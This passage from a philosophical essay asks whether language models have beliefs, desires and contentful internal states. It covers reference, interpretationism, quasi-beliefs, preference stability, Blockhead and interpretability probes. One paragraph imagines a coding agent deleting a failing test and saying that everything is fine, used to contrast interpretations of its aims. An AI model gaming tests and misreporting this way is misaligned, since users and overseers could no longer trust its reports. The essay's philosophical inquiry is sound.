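- *The designers.* Lederman and Mahowald reject this because of the two teams with the same model.
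- *The user.* She may intend the name to refer to whoever best fits the description. But if a random process happened to generate the same prompt, they think the name would still refer to Robespierre, even though there was no user.
- *The reader.* A reader could also understand a sentence that the wind had written in sand. Cappelen and Dever can exclude this case, because they assign the meaning that would give readers the most knowledge, and the wind's writing is too random to inform anyone. But suppose a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the weather from it, yet the noise wouldn't be an English word.

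They consider the last option the most promising for someone who denies that models have attitudes, and don't claim to have refuted it.

If models have attitudes, Kripke's theory offers a simple explanation of how a name invented by a model can refer to someone. On this theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular individual. GPT-4 could have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, just as Anna might intend a nickname to refer to her neighbour. Anyone who denies that models have intentions has to find another theory of how names begin, or deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference provides some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions of the kind that interpretationists describe.

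Stone and Stojnić offer a different theory. Suppose a friend plays the same game and has the politician Paul Barras in mind, but misremembers his life and gives the same description as GPT-4. Stone and Stojnić think her text would still be about Robespierre, whatever she intended. This is open to doubt, because one could judge that she said false things about Barras, just as Lucy's statement about the incompleteness proof was about Peano although what she said fitted Gödel. But "Peano" already had a use and "Marion Starlight" didn't, so what "Marion Starlight" refers to depends more on the description.

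A defender of inherited meaning could build on this difference. The words "pamphlet", "monarchy" and "executed" have ordinary histories, and English speakers have a convention of introducing a name together with a description. So "Marion Starlight" might refer to whoever fits the text, even if nobody intended it to. But most of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. If it fitted both men equally well, the convention wouldn't settle which of them the name referred to, but an intention could. One could look for signs of such an intention by asking the model more questions, such as when Marion Starlight was born, to see whether its answers consistently fitted one man.

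### Meaningful text from a system without content

Most accounts on which a model's text has literal meaning are compatible with the model's internal states having no content, just as a photocopier can produce pages about Shakespeare although nothing inside it is about him. These accounts explain the meaning by the history of the words, the conventions of English or the designers' purposes, and none of these requires an activation to be about anything. Stone and Stojnić do require the model to select one word rather than another, but it could do this through internal states that differ in their causes and effects and have no content. They compare the model with a chess program, whose outputs count as moves because it acts in accordance with the rules, whether or not it intends to follow them.

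A system's internal states may also represent things even if its words mean nothing. Mallory points out that this could be true of a parrot's brain or a neural network. So a reader who learns something about Paris from a chatbot's sentence can't conclude from the sentence's meaning alone that any activation in the model is about Paris. The exception would be a sentence that could have its meaning only if the model intended something by it, which is why it matters whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.

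## Interpreting a language model as a believer

Lederman and Mahowald count invented names such as "Marion Starlight" as some evidence that language models have attitudes. Interpretationists also have a more direct argument, which doesn't depend on unusual uses of words:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it makes sense of its behaviour and predicts it well in a wide range of circumstances.
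2. Ascribing beliefs and desires to language models does this.
3. So language models have beliefs and desires.

An informal experiment shows why step 2 is attractive. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and its later answers followed from this one. It said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader called Sally who wants to see the town where her favourite author married should go there. Frankish doubts that anyone could have predicted these replies without ascribing to the system the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. From the design stance, one could predict that it would give a suitable reply, but not which one.

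Step 1 is interpretationism, so critics of that view will reject the argument at that step. People who accept step 1 still have to decide which thing the argument is about.

### Which system is the believer

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that the bare function from tokens to probabilities does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks it is reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in the function, but misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive. An encyclopedia also contains information about Balzac but has no beliefs about him. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that a state can represent the world without being a belief. For example, a desire for rain represents rain, just as a belief that it is raining does.

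Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), compares several candidates for what a user is talking to. The table adds another candidate, the character that a chatbot presents.

| Candidate | Behaviour to interpret | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained parameters | None | They are numbers, and do nothing until a machine uses them |
| One machine running the model | Fragments of many people's conversations | A single conversation can move from machine to machine |
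| The running model, on whatever machines | Its replies, wherever they come from | A company can switch models halfway through a conversation, and the user may still seem to be talking to the same thing |
| One conversation | All the replies in it | It may be short, and may contain several characters |
| A character | The replies given in that role | The user can end the role at any moment |

Chalmers prefers the conversation, or more exactly what he calls a thread, which is a series of running copies of the model, each the successor of the one before. Each time the user writes something, a program sends the whole conversation so far to a running copy, which may not be the one that replied last time. The new copy counts as the old one's successor because it receives this history, which serves as a memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which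 keeps its contents even if a different computer handles each click.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that threads may be less unified than they look. Many models process different tokens with different sets of parameters. Two models could also take turns producing one token each, and Congdon expects that the conversation would still make sense. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist only token by token. This may describe the computation fairly, but an interpretationist needs a larger unit, because a single token shows no pattern. If one set of beliefs and desires predicted what the two alternating models wrote, she would ascribe it to the pair.

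On her theory, she should draw the boundary where ascribing attitudes predicts most, and this may differ between attitudes. The belief that Paris is in France helps to predict nearly every conversation with the same model, so it is natural to ascribe it to the running model. If a user mentions that her sister is called Maya, the resulting belief helps to predict only that conversation. *The Artificial Self* similarly argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity.

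Characters are a harder case. Jonathan Birch, quoted in *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, compares a chatbot's friendly persona with Frodo Baggins: we can speak of the character, but it doesn't correspond to anything that persists in the world. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody can ask Frodo a new question, whereas a user can ask the lighthouse keeper as many as she likes and predict his answers from his worry about the oil. But if she types that the game is over, the worry disappears. An interpreter who had ascribed to the system the aim of playing a worried keeper would have predicted both the worry and its end, while one who had ascribed the worry itself to the system would not have expected it to end this way. Shanahan also recommends describing what conversational agents produce as role play.

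Congdon thinks role play makes talk of belief unhelpful. If a user tells a chatbot to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse at once, so he regards them as predictions tied to a context rather than psychological states. But some beliefs have to survive the change of role. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot to play a man who always lies about where Balzac married. To predict that the man will name some town other than Berdychiv, she has to ascribe to the system the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

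### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers notes that most philosophers don't think being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one. He therefore proposes a new word, with this definition:

*S* has a quasi-belief that *p* if *S*'s behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes that *p*.

Quasi-desires are defined in the same way. An interpretationist would say that meeting the same condition is what it takes to have a belief, but Chalmers only uses it to stipulate what "quasi-belief" means, so his definition can't be wrong about belief. He stresses that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba robot vacuum with a map of an apartment quasi-believes that the apartment occupies a certain space and quasi-desires to travel across it, though it need not have any mental states. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models have beliefs or that they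 lack them.

The term "quasi-belief" is useful when it does not matter whether the belief is real. A programmer who wants to know whether a chatbot will write commands for Linux or for Windows can ask whether it quasi-believes that she uses Linux, without settling whether it has a mind.

Congdon complains that the term covers too much, since one could say that even ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about its users. Someone who knew ELIZA's few rules could predict its behavior at least as well without mentioning desires, so Dennett would exclude it as he excluded the lectern. Chalmers could require an appropriate interpretation scheme to pass the same test.

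The term "quasi-belief" doesn't help to explain content, though. Anyone who says that a chatbot quasi-believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv still has to explain why this state is about Balzac. Chalmers's definition leaves that to the interpretation scheme. If the scheme is simply to read the chatbot's text as English, it relies on a meaning that the text may have for other reasons.

### What a chatbot wants

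An interpreter also has to say what a chatbot is trying to do. Frankish thinks its only aim is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply cooperatively, by Paul Grice's standards for conversation. Replies should be informative enough, true or well supported, relevant and clear. An instruction can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction or verse.

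Frankish starts from Dennett's rule that we should ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People inform and warn each other because they need other people's cooperation to survive, but a chatbot has no need that informing somebody would meet. A chess computer has no needs either, but to predict its moves we have to ascribe to it at least the desire to play chess. According to Frankish, we can likewise predict what a chatbot will say by ascribing to it the desire to play the chat game, and ascribing richer desires doesn't improve our predictions. On his view, a chatbot has millions of beliefs but only this one desire, so it isn't advising Sally when it tells her to visit Berdychiv.

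Frankish argues that people, unlike language models, aren't only playing the chat game, because what they say is connected with a great deal that they do without words. If Anna warns Ben about the ice on the step, she may also hold his arm and fetch some salt. The desire that Ben shouldn't fall explains all three actions, while a desire to make suitable remarks explains only the warning.

This is a good reason to ascribe more desires to Anna, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has only one. Developers train many chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a poison, and a refusal isn't cooperative by Grice's standards. Frankish could add refusals to the rules of the game. But if we can turn every regularity in a chatbot's replies into a rule, it means little to say that the chatbot has a single desire. Congdon thinks that support for animal welfare persists across the models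 called Claude, although he considers such lasting preferences rare.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), leave the question more open. On their account of interpretationism, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. They first ask whether producing text gives a chatbot enough ways to act. They don't think being limited to text is a serious obstacle, because they see no reason to deny beliefs and desires to a person whose whole life took place in text.

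They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024), in which models played economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4 made the same offers either way, but asked for a smaller share as responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can plan around other players. The evidence is fairly weak, since a model could have picked up these adjustments from the large amount people have written about such games. Goldstein and Levinstein don't regard it as decisive either, and they are more worried that a chatbot's behaviour may be too unstable to interpret.

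### Whether the behaviour is stable enough

In another of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT's answer was that Balzac married in Paris. More generally, slightly rewording a question can change a chatbot's answer a good deal. Someone with a goal adapts her methods to circumstances but doesn't usually drop the goal because a question was phrased differently.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation involves a different agent. A chatbot that plays chess on Tuesday may want to win, even if the one that wrote poetry on Monday had no interest in chess. This works well if the agents share most of their beliefs and differ mainly in their task, because a short description then covers them all. But if every change of wording produces a new agent with new beliefs, the interpreter would have to start again each time, and would have little behaviour left to predict once she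 had finished.

The other reply is that a chatbot has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. An interpreter can test this if they state the goal in advance. A chatbot that wants to please should shift its answers towards what the user seems to think, but it has no reason to shift them when the user lists the same two options in a different order. Explaining every inconsistency as a lie would be like explaining the lectern's stillness by its wish to stay where it is.

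Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for stable preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted the choices with a formula that gives each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*):

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives an 84% chance of choosing the one with the higher average. Not every set of choices fits such a formula. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes would have circular preferences in two of the eight possible cases, preferring *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, or the reverse. Mazeika and colleagues found that models'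 separately sampled choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell give a reason for caution in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that survey measurements of models' cultural values were very unstable when the format of the questions changed.

Both findings could be true of the same model. Suppose it chooses a new library over a new swimming pool 80% of the time when the library comes first in the question, and 40% of the time when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it chooses the library 60% of the time, a mild preference that could fit into a consistent ranking of many outcomes. But changing the order moves the result by 40 percentage points, while the average is only 10 points away from an even split. An interpreter who knew the ranking would predict averages well but single answers much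 less well.

Dennett could still count the preference as a real pattern, as he did with the bars in a picture where a third of the dots were wrong. But the effect of the order isn't random, so an interpreter who also knows that the model favours whatever comes first will make better predictions. This habit doesn't look like a desire for anything, so the model's beliefs and desires don't explain everything that is predictable about it.

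Chalmers expects objections that language models are too unstable to interpret. He replies that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to begin, even if a model is too inconsistent in some areas to have quasi-beliefs there. This is plausible for beliefs about well-known facts, such as where Paris is, but the core may be much smaller for desires.

### Blockhead

Perfectly stable and sensible replies may not be enough for a system to have beliefs. In 1981, Ned Block described a possible counterexample, a machine that philosophers call Blockhead. Its programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a tester types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

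Because the programmers included only sensible conversations, we can predict Blockhead's replies as well as a person's by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Step 1 therefore implies that Blockhead has beliefs. But Blockhead only looks up the next line, and any intelligence in its replies seems to belong to the programmers.

No one could build Blockhead. If the tester had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns could go in 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ ways, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters can't store a separate reply for every conversation. This supports Dennett's point about rich behaviour, but Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

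An interpretationist could accept that Blockhead has beliefs, on the ground that the pattern in its replies is real wherever it came from. Chalmers readily says that it has quasi-beliefs. Alternatively, she could follow Lewis and require an interpretation to also fit the facts about a system's internal workings, which would let her exclude systems that only look up their replies. The second option seems better, but it makes step 2 harder to establish, because transcripts alone can't show how a model produces its text.

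The problem also arises in practice, because a model may look up some answers and work out others. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained on modular addition, the kind we do on a clock face. Early in training, the network got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones. It acquired a general method only after much more training. A tester who used only sums from the training data would have seen no difference between the two stages.

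### Looking inside

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that researchers who want to know whether a model is intelligent should study how it works. He criticizes a report on GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, who gave the model tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed sparks of general intelligence.

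Grzankowski thinks such tests work for children because of what we already know about them. If a child correctly points to where someone with a false belief will look for the cookies, we are entitled to conclude that she is thinking about that person's belief, because her brain is much like the brains of adults who think this way. We have similar but more limited knowledge about a crow that bends a straw to get at food. We have no such knowledge about a language model, which learned from far more text than any child and may reach the same answers in a very different way.

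He compares language models with Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. Hans was responding to slight movements that people made without realising it. But the example doesn't show that one has to look inside a system to find such a mistake, because the psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed this one by changing the test. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. An interpretationist can say that "Hans knows arithmetic" was a poor interpretation because it predicted his behaviour only under special conditions.

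Blockhead supports Grzankowski's argument better, since no further questions within the hour would expose it. He still thinks language models show real sparks of intelligence, not just mimicry, but he thinks the reason to believe this lies in their internal workings. Researchers also look for beliefs there, using probes.

### The charge of over-ascription

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), DeVita argues that interpretationists ascribe mental states too freely. Words like "believe" and "want" imply things about the brains and psychology of living creatures, so applying them to AI systems causes confusion. We could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to survey an apartment for dust, but DeVita thinks this explanation "isn't tracking reality". Quasi-beliefs avoid the confusion, but he finds them hollow. A model might have rich computational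 states of its own that someone who spoke only of quasi-beliefs could miss.

DeVita wants to replace this vocabulary with diagrams he calls cognitive graphs. A K-state, the counterpart of knowledge, leads from a query through a base of information to an output. A B-state, the counterpart of belief, also attaches a degree of certainty between 0 and 1 to the output. A D-state, the counterpart of desire, ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal and returns the best one.

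An interpretationist will answer that DeVita assumes that having a belief requires an inner state like those in a brain, which interpretationists deny. His graphs also seem easier to satisfy than the interpretationist's test. A library catalogue takes a query, consults a store of information and returns an output, so it appears to have K-states, although nobody predicts it better by treating it as a rational agent. And a D-state involves a goal, which an account of desire ought to explain.

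*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a more moderate view, on which we should be somewhat willing to ascribe to models mental states that don't demand much, such as belief and desire. It responds to two common arguments for debunking talk of models' minds. The first is that a model's humanlike behaviour breaks down when conditions change, and the second is that the behaviour can be explained by how training produced it. Neither argument is decisive. Ben may fail a puzzle about trains because of its odd wording and still believe that trains run on rails. And even if training fully explains a model's reply, the model may still have a belief, just as the stockbroker could have beliefs even though the Martians could explain his behaviour by physics.

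### Borrowed English

All these arguments assume that the model's sentences have their ordinary English meanings. Frankish ascribes a belief about Balzac to ChatGPT because it produced sentences containing the name "Balzac", which in English are about Balzac. But on most accounts of how a model's text gets its meaning, those sentences would be about him even if the model had no attitudes. The interpreter may therefore be ascribing to the model, as a belief, content that the text gets from English speakers. Unlike the problem raised by the regress argument, this one remains even if nobody has to carry out the interpretation.

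Davidson's radical interpreter had to work out what "tiva" meant by watching the weather. Suppose Anna tried the same with a chatbot trained entirely on a language she can't read. Frankish imagines such a case and observes that she could predict that its replies would be appropriate, but not what they would be. With enough transcripts, she might learn which strings usually follow which others, but she would have no weather to match them with. She would have only a network of connections between strings, and Newman's theorem shows that such a network fits countless subjects.

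The problem is sharper in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community, where people write our sentences but mean different things by them, and a model trained on their text is identical to ours. If their sentence "Balzac married in Berdychiv" describes where two rivers meet, an interpreter from this community would ascribe to the model a belief about rivers. She would predict the model's next sentence just as well as Frankish does. If only one of these interpretations is right for a given model, predictive success can't be what makes it right.

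An interpretationist could appeal to the history of the training text, since Dennett counts a system's past dealings with its surroundings among the relevant facts. That wouldn't by itself make the content derived, just as learning from a textbook didn't make the pupil's belief about Paris derived. But an interpreter who couldn't read the pupil's language could still see her point to Paris on a map, take a train there or look surprised on arriving in Lyon. A system that only produces text provides no such evidence, so everything the interpreter says about its beliefs depends on what the words already mean.

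People hold some beliefs in almost the same way as a chatbot might. Frankish compares a chatbot's beliefs with what Dennett calls opinions, which are commitments to sentences. Someone might say in a quiz that quarks have half-integer spin without being able to explain what this means. We would probably still say she believes it, and that her belief is about quarks because of what physicists mean by the word. But she also has many beliefs that show in what she does. If a chatbot only produces text, all its beliefs would be like the one about quarks.

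Frankish considers describing ChatGPT as believing that "Balzac married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to use in the chat game. He suspects that this description would predict the replies as well as ascribing a belief about Balzac does, and would then be just another notation for that belief. But the two beliefs have different truth conditions. If English speakers began to call Paris "Berdychiv", the belief about the sentence would become false, because the sentence would no longer be true, while the belief about Balzac would stay true. A cautious interpretationist, who ascribes only what all the best interpretations agree on, could not ascribe the belief about Balzac unless something other than the text favoured it.

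### Acting outside the conversation

Tools could provide the missing kind of evidence. Suppose a model controls the heating of a greenhouse. A thermometer sends it readings, and some of the strings it produces open a hot-water valve, switch on an electric heater or order spare parts. Carol can't read any of these strings, but she notices that the valve opens when the greenhouse gets cold. When she jams the valve, the electric heater comes on. When she breaks the heater, a van delivers a new one. Without translating any of the strings, Carol can now predict that the system will find some way to keep the greenhouse warm, and she can ascribe to it a desire to do so.

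Goldstein and Levinstein describe real systems that act in comparable ways. Google's PaLM-E, which combines a language model with a robotic arm, can find a bag of potato chips among other objects and pick it up when asked. Coding agents divide a large task into steps, write code in several files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes that a certain file contains an error and wants to meet the user's specification. An interpreter can partly check this without relying on a reading of the agent's English, by seeing which file the agent changes and whether the program then runs.

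Frankish ascribes richer desires to people because of what they do without words, so these systems challenge his view that a model has only one aim. He could answer that the commands are still text, and so are further moves in the chat game. But the two interpretations sometimes lead to different predictions. Suppose an agent can't get a program to pass its tests. If it wants the program to work, it should keep looking for the fault or report that it has failed. If it wants only to produce a suitable reply, it might delete the failing test and say that everything is fine. An interpreter would need to observe many such cases before choosing between the two interpretations.

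Goldstein and Levinstein also give three reasons for caution. An agent gets its goals from the user's instructions, it usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and, as Raphaël Millière argues, training may give it only shallow tendencies that change with the prompt. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a plumber who mends a tap at a customer's request still wants to mend it. The second limits how long a believer lasts, and wouldn't apply to a system that kept its own notes between sessions. The third is the problem of instability again, which is as serious for actions as for answers.

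Tool use also provides independent evidence for only a limited range of contents. Like Dennett's thermostat, Carol's system could regulate the water in a tank equally well, so it would take many more connections to show that its states are about the air in a greenhouse. Someone also had to decide which string would open the valve, but once that connection exists, the string opens the valve whether or not anyone understands it as a command.

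No tool connects a model with Balzac, who died in 1850. An interpretationist could try to extend content from the beliefs that tools support to the model's other beliefs, as Chalmers's Sally extended a concept of distance to places she couldn't see. Suppose an agent books train tickets to Berdychiv and also answers questions about Balzac's wedding there. If it learns from a timetable that the town has a new name, it should use that name both when it books the next ticket and when it tells a traveller how to get to the place where Balzac married. If it does both, its talk about the wedding has some connection with a place it can send people to. If it changes only the bookings, the interpreter has less reason to think that its sentences about Balzac express beliefs about the same town.

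## Conceptual roles inside a language model

If an agent learns a town's new name and uses it both to book trains and to answer questions about Balzac, something inside the agent must connect the two tasks. An interpretationist can be satisfied with the pattern in its behaviour, but a conceptual role theorist wants to find the connections. Some critics think no such connections could give meaning to the states of a model that has learned only from text.

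### The octopus

The best-known version of this criticism comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their story, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how each islander will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It copes well with small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

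*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) explains the definitions behind this story. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks, pixels or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. So they think someone who receives only form cannot learn meaning.

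The bear has turned out to be a weak example, because people have written so much about bears that today's chatbots readily give advice about them. The point that the octopus couldn't recognise a coconut is harder to dismiss. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, accept this, but they deny that "coconut" would therefore mean nothing to the octopus. We can think about an aphid-sized accordion, although there aren't any, and about a perpetual motion machine, although there couldn't be one. We also know what a postage stamp is without having considered everything that could be one, such as a piece of clear glass or, among intelligent ants, a scent. Roughly, a postage stamp is something people buy and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept therefore depends on its relations to concepts like payment and delivery.

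On this view, we can tell what a model's states mean only by examining how they are related to each other, not from the model's architecture, its training data or the task its developers set it. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model can learn the right relations from text because people's reasoning produced the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never received data about zinc ions.

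This is a good argument that reference is not the whole of meaning. But "aphid-sized accordion" is meaningful because "aphid" and "accordion" are, and people have encountered both aphids and accordions. Piantadosi and Hill claim less than their title suggests, since they treat reference as one optional aspect of a conceptual role. They compare a model's concepts with the incomplete concept of water that people had before they knew its chemical composition. But those people could already drink water and point to it, while the octopus has no such contact with the things its words refer to.

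### Similar vectors and good inferences

Piantadosi and Hill appeal to two quite different relations between internal states. One is similarity. Words that people consider similar tend to have similar vectors, and researchers have matched up the vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them without a dictionary. The other is inference, which they invoke by mentioning models that solve logic problems not found in their training data.

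The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

This stays the same if we swap *u* and *v*, whereas an inference usually works in only one direction. Anna can infer "Rusty is a fox" from "Rusty is a vixen", but not the other way round. Words with similar vectors can also exclude each other. People write "hot" and "cold" in much the same contexts, such as sentences about soup or the weather, so a system that learns from contexts will tend to give them similar vectors, even though soup that is hot isn't cold.

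A model can use its vectors asymmetrically. When an attention head compares two tokens, it treats them differently, so exchanging them can change the result. If a model's states have inferential roles, we should look for them in what the model computes from its vectors rather than in how close together the vectors are.

### Maps of places and colours

Researchers often use places and colours to study similarity, because they can compare a model's arrangement of them with a real map or with measurements of human colour vision. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment on street intersections in Manhattan. The experimenters recorded the intersections' internal features in a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. They fitted a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from these features, using 80% of the intersections, and tested it on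 the other 20%. The formula's *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, was 0.988 for both coordinates. The typical error was therefore only about √(1 − 0.988) ≈ 11% of the standard deviation of the intersections' positions.

Repeating this with a network of the same design but random parameters lowered *R*² to 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, with typical errors of about 70%. Training therefore made a large difference. But the formula still accounted for about half the variation in location when applied to the untrained network, so a moderately good map is only weak evidence of what a network has learned.

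A probe may also succeed by using word associations that have little to do with geography. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines static word vectors, which stay the same whatever the context. The names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while places further west were closer to "ucla" and "anaheim". Some words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of them is a coordinate. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation, but a probe can combine many such words. These associations do carry geographic information, since Britain is east of America, but a state that a probe uses to predict longitude might have more to do with varieties of English than with location.

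*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the positions of named landmarks from a language model's final states, and concluded that the model had built a coherent overall map from local relations between places. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used descriptions of places instead of names, and found the most precise information in the later layers. But the prompt asked for the coordinates, so we would expect the model to be working them out by then. A neural network probe can also do some of the calculation itself, so its success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's of how the model arranges its information.

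Even a good linear probe can misrepresent the shape of the world. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), which recovered only rough positions from place names, notes that longitude is a loop. This doesn't matter within an area as small as Manhattan, but a probe that treats longitude as a straight line puts two places on the equator at 179° east and 179° west 358° apart, when they are only 2° apart.

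Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text recovers key features of how colours are related. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is more detailed. For each layer, it compares the distances between a model's states for different colours with distances in CIE-LAB, a colour space designed so that distance roughly matches the difference people see. It also compares how the model arranges the same colours when they are described in different languages. If these arrangements differed a great deal, the model might have learned how speakers of each language talk about colour without learning how the colours themselves are related.

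Even a close match would not show that the model uses the arrangement. *World Modeling in Transformers* reports that the network uses some other spatial information, but does not show that it uses the map of intersections.

### Replacing Texas with California

To find out whether a state has a role in inference, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to finish about the capital of the US state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". They found that the model used an intermediate step, though it could have produced this answer just by associating Dallas with Austin.

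The researchers first trained a replacement for some of the model's components that splits activations into many separate features, and then traced how these features affect one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features recorded while the model processed a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model produced "Sacramento" instead.

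This is much better evidence of a conceptual role than a map is. The features for Texas connect Dallas with Austin, and replacing them with features from another sentence changes the answer accordingly. But the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, and they reported that their tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

It is also unclear whether the model has inferred anything. The features for Texas are more like a word than a sentence. If Anna answered the same question, she would believe that Dallas is in Texas, and someone could persuade her that it isn't. The experiment does not identify a state in the model that has the role of this belief. Harman also assigned roles to concepts, but he described them in terms of thoughts that a thinker accepts.

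### Next words and degrees of belief

Field's definition of conceptual role uses probabilities, but these are degrees of belief in claims, whereas a language model computes probabilities for tokens. The shared use of probabilities might make his definition seem easier to apply. Suppose Anna is 90% sure that Rex is asleep on the sofa. She uses "couch" as another word for a sofa, so she is also 90% sure that he is asleep on the couch. Now suppose a model receives the words "Rex is asleep on the" and gives a probability of 0.40 to "sofa", 0.25 to "couch" and 0.10 to "floor", with the rest spread over other words.

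These numbers can't be degrees of belief in the corresponding claims. Anna's two degrees of belief add up to 1.8, which is reasonable because both claims can be true together. The model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have to add up to 1 because only one token can come next. The difference between 0.40 and 0.25 reflects which word a writer is likely to use. A preceding page of American English might reverse the difference, even though Rex would be in the same place. If we put these numbers into Field's definition, the two sentences would have different roles for the model merely because one word is more common.

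A researcher could instead ask the model whether Rex is on the sofa and use the probability of "yes" as its degree of belief. This is better because "yes" and "no" compete as a claim and its denial do. But it is still the probability of a word, and if a user has asked the model to play a liar, the model may give "yes" a high probability while believing that Rex is somewhere else. A theorist would therefore have to explain when a model's answers express what it believes, and Field's definition doesn't help because it takes degrees of belief for granted.

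### Do models support Brandom?

Robert Brandom's inferentialism explains content by norms of inference, so it doesn't require a measure of belief. Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa argued in 2024 that language models fit Brandom's theory well, partly because models process words through their relations to other words, and partly because human feedback introduces norms.

Current models should surprise anyone who thought a system could never learn to reason about coconuts from text alone. But a causal theorist can explain their success by saying that people write about coconuts as they do because of what coconuts are like. So the fact that models reason well doesn't show that content consists in inference. Brandom's own account also covers more than relations between sentences. For him, people's use of "red" includes calling things red when they see them and acting on what others tell them, which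 a model trained only on text doesn't do.

The norms are a bigger problem. Piantadosi and Hill report that larger models come closer to people's tendency to let an argument's subject matter affect how they judge its logic. If a model accepts a bad argument because its conclusion sounds plausible, Brandom can call this a mistake only because members of a community treat it as one. If only the users and raters hold anyone to these norms, it is hard to see how the model's claims could have underived content. A model could have a better claim to take part in the practice if it held its users to what they had said. It would still have to treat their statements as reasons, and not just produce the kind of objection that people usually write.

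### The mirrored colour circle

Even if the model draws inferences, the relations among its states may not determine what those states are about. Suppose a model's states for colour words form a circle like the circle of hues, with red at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°. We can reflect this circle by moving each hue from angle θ to 180° − θ.

| Word | Ordinary hue | Hue after reflection |
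|---|---|---|
| "red" | red (0°) | green (180°) |
| "orange" | orange (45°) | yellowish green (135°) |
| "yellow" | yellow (90°) | yellow (90°) |
| "green" | green (180°) | red (0°) |
| "blue" | blue (270°) | blue (270°) |

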